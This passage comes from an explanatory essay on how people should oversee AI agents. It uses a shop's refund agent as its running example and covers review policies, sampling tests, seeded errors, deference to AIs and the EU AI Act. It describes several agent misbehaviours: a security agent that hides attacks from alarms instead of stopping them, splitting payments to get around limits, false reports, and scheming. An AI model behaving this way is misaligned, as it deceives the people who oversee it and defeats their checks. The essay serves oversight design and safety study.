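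The owner could instead draw up their own plan each time and reward the agent only when it reaches the same conclusion. A flawed plan then earns approval only if the owner would have made the same mistake. But the agent learns to plan like the owner, and any better idea counts as an error. In the refund example, an agent that was right 92% of the time would drop to 85% if it learned to reproduce all the overseer's verdicts.

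It might not drop that far in practice. If the overseer's mistakes are random, they have no pattern for the agent to learn, and the agent can end up better than the overseer. But if the overseer always mistakes failed glue for ordinary wear, the agent will learn to do so too. Baig and colleagues saw a hint of this in TASTE when they showed models examples of the researchers' past preferences. The models often just picked up which techniques a particular researcher liked.

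The owner could avoid both problems by waiting to see which plans made money and rewarding the agent for those. But each result would take years, and the shop would never start enough businesses to teach the agent much.

### Does the overseer need to know what the agent knows?

Lenient and strict review can both lead to bad decisions when the agent knows things that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the agent has learned from ten years of orders that people who buy the shop's most popular rucksack rarely come back. It recommends dropping the rucksack, but the pattern is spread over thousands of orders and the agent can't explain it simply. If the owner rejects whatever they don't understand, they will keep selling the rucksack, but if they accept unexplained advice, they will also accept advice that only looks good.

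The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for the problem of ensuring that an overseer can work out everything an AI agent knows about how good a proposed action is. If the overseer can't do this, rewarding actions that look good doesn't reliably reward good actions.

In computer security, for example, an AI's decisions can be hard to check. Someone trains an agent to protect their network and rewards it whenever they see no sign of an attack. The agent might learn to stop attacks, or it might learn to keep them from setting off the alarm. The owner could watch all the data that crosses the network and still not know which the agent had learned, because they may not understand what the data shows.

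Overseers can require the agent to explain its decisions. This helps when they can check the explanation, but otherwise it rewards whichever explanation is most convincing. They can also give low marks to any action they don't understand. This limits the agent to ideas the overseers can follow, and it is hard to apply consistently because every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

Christiano hopes to strengthen the overseer instead, for example by giving a person a team of AI assistants that together know more than the agent. It is an open question whether such a team could recover everything the agent learned in training, because gradual training on huge amounts of data can teach an agent to recognize patterns that nobody, including the assistants, can put into words.

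Most overseers may not need to know everything an agent knows. Carlsmith describes a manager whose code reviews catch innocent mistakes but would miss a bug that a programmer hid on purpose. The reviews are good enough if the manager has strong reasons to think that the programmer isn't hiding anything. Similarly, an overseer with good evidence that an agent reports what it knows can just ask it about the rucksack. An overseer with less evidence of the agent's honesty needs to know more of what the agent knows.

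### The argument that deference will become hard to avoid

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that people will find it increasingly impractical to avoid deferring, because an organisation that checks everything will fall behind rivals that don't. Greenblatt also expects that once AIs are capable enough, people won't be able to keep control of an AI that is working against them, however much they check.

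Under the full deference Greenblatt describes, AIs would do nearly all the work of building their successors and making them safe, manage other dangers, and make the strategic decisions. People could hand over one kind of task at a time, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

Several conditions should hold first:

- The AIs aren't *scheming*, which means secretly working against the people they serve.
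- They try to do a good job even on open-ended work that nobody can check.
- Their judgment is about as good as that of top human experts, including on strategy and on questions with little feedback.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of years or decades of work.
- They continue to accept correction from people.

Greenblatt also recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

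Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs, even if imperfect, will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", where AIs are trustworthy and wise enough to make their successors more so. Given a good start, he guesses the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be far better.

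The main difficulty is knowing when the conditions hold. Two of them concern work that nobody can check, so any test has to extrapolate from work that people can check. Greenblatt proposes behavioural tests, but for most of the essay he makes the large assumption that developers have already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests badly misleading. The results from TASTE and Epoch also suggest that current models fall short on judgment even where people can make the comparison.

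Greenblatt could reply that deference should be compared with the alternatives. He would defer once his best guess was that deferring was safer than not deferring, and he accepts that deferring then might still be extremely dangerous. Read that way, the argument supports preparing for deference and trying to delay it, but not handing over today's hard-to-check decisions just because competitors might.

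### How honest agents could produce a misleading safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, worry even about AIs that aren't scheming. They consider a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next generation of agents safe, which then does the same for its successor. At each step, someone has to combine all the research into one estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming.

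These decisions are hard to check partly because developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it tells them about what the powerful AI would do. An honest agent can get that judgment wrong, and a human reviewer can make the same mistake.

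The research can also lead to a wrong conclusion even when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming but share an assumption about how such agents work. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer initially considers the agent equally likely to be safe or scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe. If the papers were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds that the agent is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1%.

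Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent would pass all ten tests as easily as a safe one. The chance of scheming rises to about 9%, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. A hundred more papers that relied on the same assumption would barely reduce it, so one paper that tested the assumption would be more informative than all of them.

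Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why AI errors would be harder to find. Training an AI for human approval leaves the mistakes that people overlook, as in the example of the business plans. Agents trained on the same data have the same blind spots, and they produce more work than anyone can read carefully. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the AI under test that it is being tested. Later, the agents' arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

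Other sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

Carlsmith's essay gives the best answer to this. Much safety research is closer to normal science than to philosophy, and people have a good record of judging normal science. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of this work first, including experiments on which oversight methods work, and people could use the results to evaluate the research that is harder to check. The AIs would also only need to match top human experts, whose work is easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

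Bowkis and colleagues would say that even checkable work is full of small judgment calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results. They are right that errors in these calls can add up, but they don't estimate how often such errors would occur, and their comparison with human research rests mostly on argument. Human researchers might also do the same work too slowly for it to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues make their strongest case against relying on the final assessment alone. A reviewer who can't judge the whole body of evidence can still ask which assumptions most of it depends on, and have someone test those separately.

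### Keeping questions of value for people

A third view is that decisions about what people want should stay with people, however good AI judgment becomes. Greenblatt agrees, though he expects broad deference to AIs. He wants AIs to manage urgent risks while people keep control of long-run choices about values, such as how the world should be governed. In the shop, an agent may be better than the owner at forecasting profits from bike hire, but it can't decide for the owner whether an extra $10,000 a year is worth working every summer weekend.

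The most serious objection is that values and facts are hard to separate in practice. Whoever chooses the measurements and the options has already influenced the answer, as the farming experiment suggested. If the agent compares the two businesses only by profit, the owner may make the final decision without thinking about the weekends.

People can keep more control by stating what they care about before the agent starts work. The owner can ask for a comparison of hours, risk and profit, and say how much money they could afford to lose. For a safety decision, people can decide in advance how much risk they would accept and let the AI help estimate the actual risk.

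Even when people set the limit on risk, the AI's estimate can decide whether a system is released. If the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm and the AI estimates 0.8%, a small error could change the decision. People should therefore also ask for the range of plausible estimates and the assumptions behind it. If the range runs from 0.2% to 5%, the AI hasn't shown that the risk is below the limit, and people still have to decide whether to release the system without knowing if it is.

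## Writing a review policy and testing it

The shop handles thousands of refund decisions, so it can write down how it will review them and then test whether the reviews work. Testing reviews of investment advice would be slower, because the owner has to wait years to find out whether the advice was good. A *review policy* states which decisions the agent may make, how strictly an overseer reviews each kind, and which results would change these rules. Writing one takes six steps.

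1. Sort the decisions into classes.
2. Assign a level of review to each class.
3. Fix what the overseer sees, and when.
4. Record reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding.
5. Test what gets through and what overseers catch.
6. Tighten or loosen the review, then test again.

### Sorting the decisions

The shop should start by listing everything the agent can do, which may be more than anyone intended. Its refund agent might also be able to change delivery addresses, for example, because it shares a login with the support desk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises companies that sell agents to begin by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

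The shop then answers four questions about each kind of decision.

- Can the shop undo it? Refusals are easy to reverse, payments are harder, and account closures are permanent.
- What would a mistake cost, both when a wrong decision stands and when an overseer overturns a right one? The override rule needs both figures.
- How easily can someone check it? A purchase date takes seconds, a set of photographs takes minutes, and a suspicion of fraud may take hours.
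- Who decides it better? Only a measurement on this kind of decision counts. If nobody has made one, the shop should write "unknown" and review the class closely until someone does.

The first answer mostly determines whether the review must come before the decision takes effect. The other three determine how strict the review should be.

### A policy for the refund agent

The dollar limits in this example are invented.

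| Decision | Level of review | When | What the overseer sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase dates and totals | Software recalculates all of them | Before the decision takes effect | (no overseer) |
| Payments up to $50 | No review | (never) | (no overseer) |
| Payments of $50 to $200 | Bad-faith check, mostly automated | Within a day | The log beside the agent's report |
| Refusals up to $200 | Reasonableness review if the agent reports low confidence or the customer objects | Within two days | Photographs, order and policy, then the agent's reasons |
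| Payments and refusals above $200 | Reasonableness review of every one | Before the customer gets an answer | The same |
| A new general reading of the policy | Full re-decision by the manager | Before the agent uses it again | The policy and some typical claims |
| Account closures for suspected fraud | Full re-decision by two people working separately | Before the closure, during a temporary freeze | The evidence without the agent's recommendation |

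Small payments get no individual review because reviewing them would cost more than it saves. In the earlier refund example, reasonableness review left 15 fewer errors per 1,000 claims. If an error on a small payment costs $30, the review saves 45 cents a claim but takes four minutes of an overseer's time, which costs $2.

Medium payments get a bad-faith check because the main worry is an agent that works around its limits. The software adds up everything the agent has paid on each order, which would reveal a claim paid in two halves. Refusals get more attention than payments of the same size because refusing a deserving customer costs the shop more.

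Account closures get the strictest review because the shop can't undo them and hasn't measured how well the agent detects fraud. If the two people disagree, the account stays open. As with refunds, the pile should include some accounts that the agent cleared.

### What to record

The shop's software should enforce the order in the last column, for example by hiding the agent's reasons until the overseer has noted the most important facts.

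If only overrides need a written reason, a tired overseer has an incentive to agree because it is less work. Agreeing should require a written reason too, so that both take the same effort. One sentence is enough, but it should name a piece of evidence, such as "photo 3 shows coating worn only under the straps", because someone who never opened the file could still write "agreed".

Overseers who apply reasonableness review should also mark the decisions they uphold but would have made differently. In the refund example, an overseer who decided independently disagreed with the agent on about 20% of claims, so an overseer who upholds 200 decisions should mark a few dozen of them. An overseer who marks none is probably not forming their own view.

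Each record also needs the agent and policy versions so that the shop can later tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

### Testing what gets through

To find out how many bad decisions survive, the shop picks accepted decisions at random, including those nobody reviewed, and has someone decide them again without seeing the first answer. This person might disagree with the agent on 60 of 300 decisions and often be mistaken, so two more people should look at each disagreement without knowing which answer was the agent's. The shop counts a decision as seriously wrong only if both conclude that no competent clerk could have made it.

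Suppose overseers find no serious errors in 300 decisions. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of *n* decisions with no serious errors puts the rate below 3/*n*, so showing that it is under 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions. Finding a few errors would raise this upper limit, but the sample would still provide one.

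| Serious errors found in 300 | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The people who re-decide the sampled cases can also miss errors. If they miss one serious error in five, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.25%.

At ten minutes each, reviewing 300 decisions takes 50 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 500. Checking for rare disasters by sampling therefore takes many hours, and the shop is better off preventing them by limiting what the agent can do. It also has to sample each class of decision separately. If one decision in 200 is an account closure, a general sample of 300 would contain only one or two.

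If the shop requires a sample of 300 with no serious errors, it will often reject a good agent. An agent with a true serious error rate of 0.5% would make at least one serious error in 78% of such samples. With a sample of 1,000, the shop could find up to four serious errors and still conclude that the rate is probably below 1%.

### Testing what overseers catch

A low error rate may just mean that the agent is good, so the shop needs to plant errors to learn whether overseers would notice if it weren't. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in US regulation. Airport security inserts fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results only the regulator knows.

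If overseers catch 20 of 25 seeded errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows that range to about 71% to 87%. The range matters when the shop estimates how many bad decisions its overseers missed. If they overturned 30 in a month, they missed seven or eight more at a catch rate of 80%, about two at 93%, and about 21 at 59%.

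Small samples are even less useful for comparing individual overseers. If one overseer catches 20 of 25 and another catches 16, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

The shop should base seeded errors on real past mistakes, since invented ones may be too easy to catch, and make sure that no seeded error can reach a customer. It should also include some correct decisions that look odd, to identify overseers who reject everything. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so even a careful test probably overstates how well overseers perform.

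The speed of the response needs testing as well. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a human review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the refund agent started paying every claim, at 40 an hour, it would make 100 payments during a delay that long.

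### When to tighten or loosen review

Some results should tighten review of a class at once:

- The overseer confirms a false report, or finds that the agent worked around a restriction.
- The agent makes a seriously wrong decision that the shop can't undo.
- A random sample contains more serious errors than the shop's limit allows.
- The developer changes the model, or the shop changes the agent's tools or policy. Review then goes back to the stricter level until a new sample is in.

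If overseers catch few of the seeded errors, the shop should give them fewer cases, hide the agent's answer from them or take the decision away from the agent. More reviews of the same kind would mostly add more misses.

Good results on a large enough sample of a class of decisions are a reason to loosen review of that class, and so is evidence that overrides do harm. Suppose reviewers compare the agent's answer with the overseer's in 50 overrides, without knowing which is which, and prefer the agent's in 35. The true share of overrides in which the agent's answer was better is probably between 55% and 82%, so if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the overseers are making the decisions worse. A month without overrides is not by itself a reason to loosen review, because an overseer who has stopped reading wouldn't override anything either.

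The shop should tighten review on fairly weak evidence but loosen it only after a test it planned in advance. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing a sample of 300 with no serious errors. If the shop repeats the test every month and loosens review after the first clean sample, that agent has a 45% chance of passing within a year.

### Limited and revocable delegation

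Each delegation should cover only one class of decisions, because an AI's good results in one class are weak evidence of how it will do in another. This also limits the damage if the evidence for delegating turns out to be misleading.

Delegation should be revocable because an agent that passed in March may fail in September, after a software update or a change in what customers claim for. The shop could have each delegation lapse after six months unless someone renews it based on new evidence. To take the work back, the shop also needs staff who can still do it, which it could check by having them handle small refunds by hand for one day each quarter.

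*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Revoking the agent's power to close accounts prevents further closures but doesn't reopen the accounts it has already closed. The shop should therefore be much slower to delegate decisions it can't undo.

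### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. An ordinary refund agent normally isn't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues class a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, though transparency rules and data protection law apply either way.

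The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight that is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

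These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

Systems already in use by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

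Article 14 doesn't prescribe a level of review or a minimum catch rate, so a provider could supply every control on the list and the overseers could still miss most errors. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the companies that use the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that those companies have only minimal duties to put the measures into practice. The companies do have to appoint overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

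Data protection law may matter sooner for a shop that closes accounts. The researcher Cornelia Kutterer notes in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires human intervention in automated decision-making, and that this involvement must be "meaningful". An overseer who confirms every closure without opening the file would probably not meet that requirement.

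### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten non-binding principles for managing AI agents in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. On human oversight, they say that people can't approve every action and should instead make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. An agent can earn more autonomy by proving reliable, but shouldn't get it by default.

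The report cites guidance from Singapore's technology regulator that names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. The table for the refund agent covers three of these but has no row for unusual behaviour. The shop could add one, for example by holding all payments if the agent pays three times its usual number of claims in an hour.

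In discussing approval fatigue, Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that users can change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience but still oversee it.

The principle doesn't specify how reliable an AI must be to earn autonomy. An organisation has to set that threshold itself, and it can use the sampling arithmetic to work out how large a sample it would need to show that the AI meets it.

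### A proposal for AI companies to disclose what agents may authorise

AI companies face the same questions with far more at stake, since their agents increasingly help to build the next models. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that the US government set a standard for what these companies disclose about it. On decisions that agents might authorise, a company would report three things:

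- which major decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally
- what share of deliberately flawed proposals the people in charge of those decisions override
- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway

Companies currently publish little about their review policies or how they test them. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the employees who review what the companies' AI monitors flag.

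The second item would be the most informative, because a list of reserved decisions means little if people approve whatever the agent proposes. It would also be the easiest to manipulate. A company that writes its own flawed proposals can make them obvious, and senior staff make so few of these decisions that a year's test might include only a handful. So outsiders should write some of the proposals, and the company should publish the number of tests along with the percentage.

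### Are human overseers scapegoats?

Critics object that human overseers often can't prevent the failures they will later be held responsible for. Suppose the shop gives one overseer 960 refund decisions in an eight-hour shift, or 30 seconds each. A proper check takes four minutes, so the overseer can examine only 120 decisions, but their name appears on all 960. If a bad decision causes a scandal, the shop can blame the overseer for approving it.

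The problem gets worse in an emergency. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them at that rate would take years, though they expect that staff could work faster in a crisis.

The law may add to the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act wrongly assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since warnings didn't prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments.

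The objection is right about many existing arrangements, but it doesn't justify removing human overseers. Somebody still has to be able to stop an agent, and an overseer with enough time and the right evidence does prevent harm. Instead, each party should be responsible for what it controls. The overseer should answer for examining the evidence and recording an honest view. The shop should answer for the workload, for what the overseer can see and for the decision to delegate. The developer should answer for defects that neither could have found.

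Seeded errors help to show whether a miss is due to the overseer or the review process. If one overseer misses an error that nine out of ten colleagues catch under the same conditions, the organization should look at how that person works. If nearly everyone misses it, as with the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among approval prompts, the process is at fault, and disciplining one person would not fix it.

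A review policy can protect overseers by capping the number of cases per shift, letting them halt the agent without asking permission, and guaranteeing that no one will lose pay over a single missed test. If the shop can't meet those terms, it should record the decisions as unreviewed. Customers would be no less protected than before, and the manager who chose to delegate would have to defend that choice.
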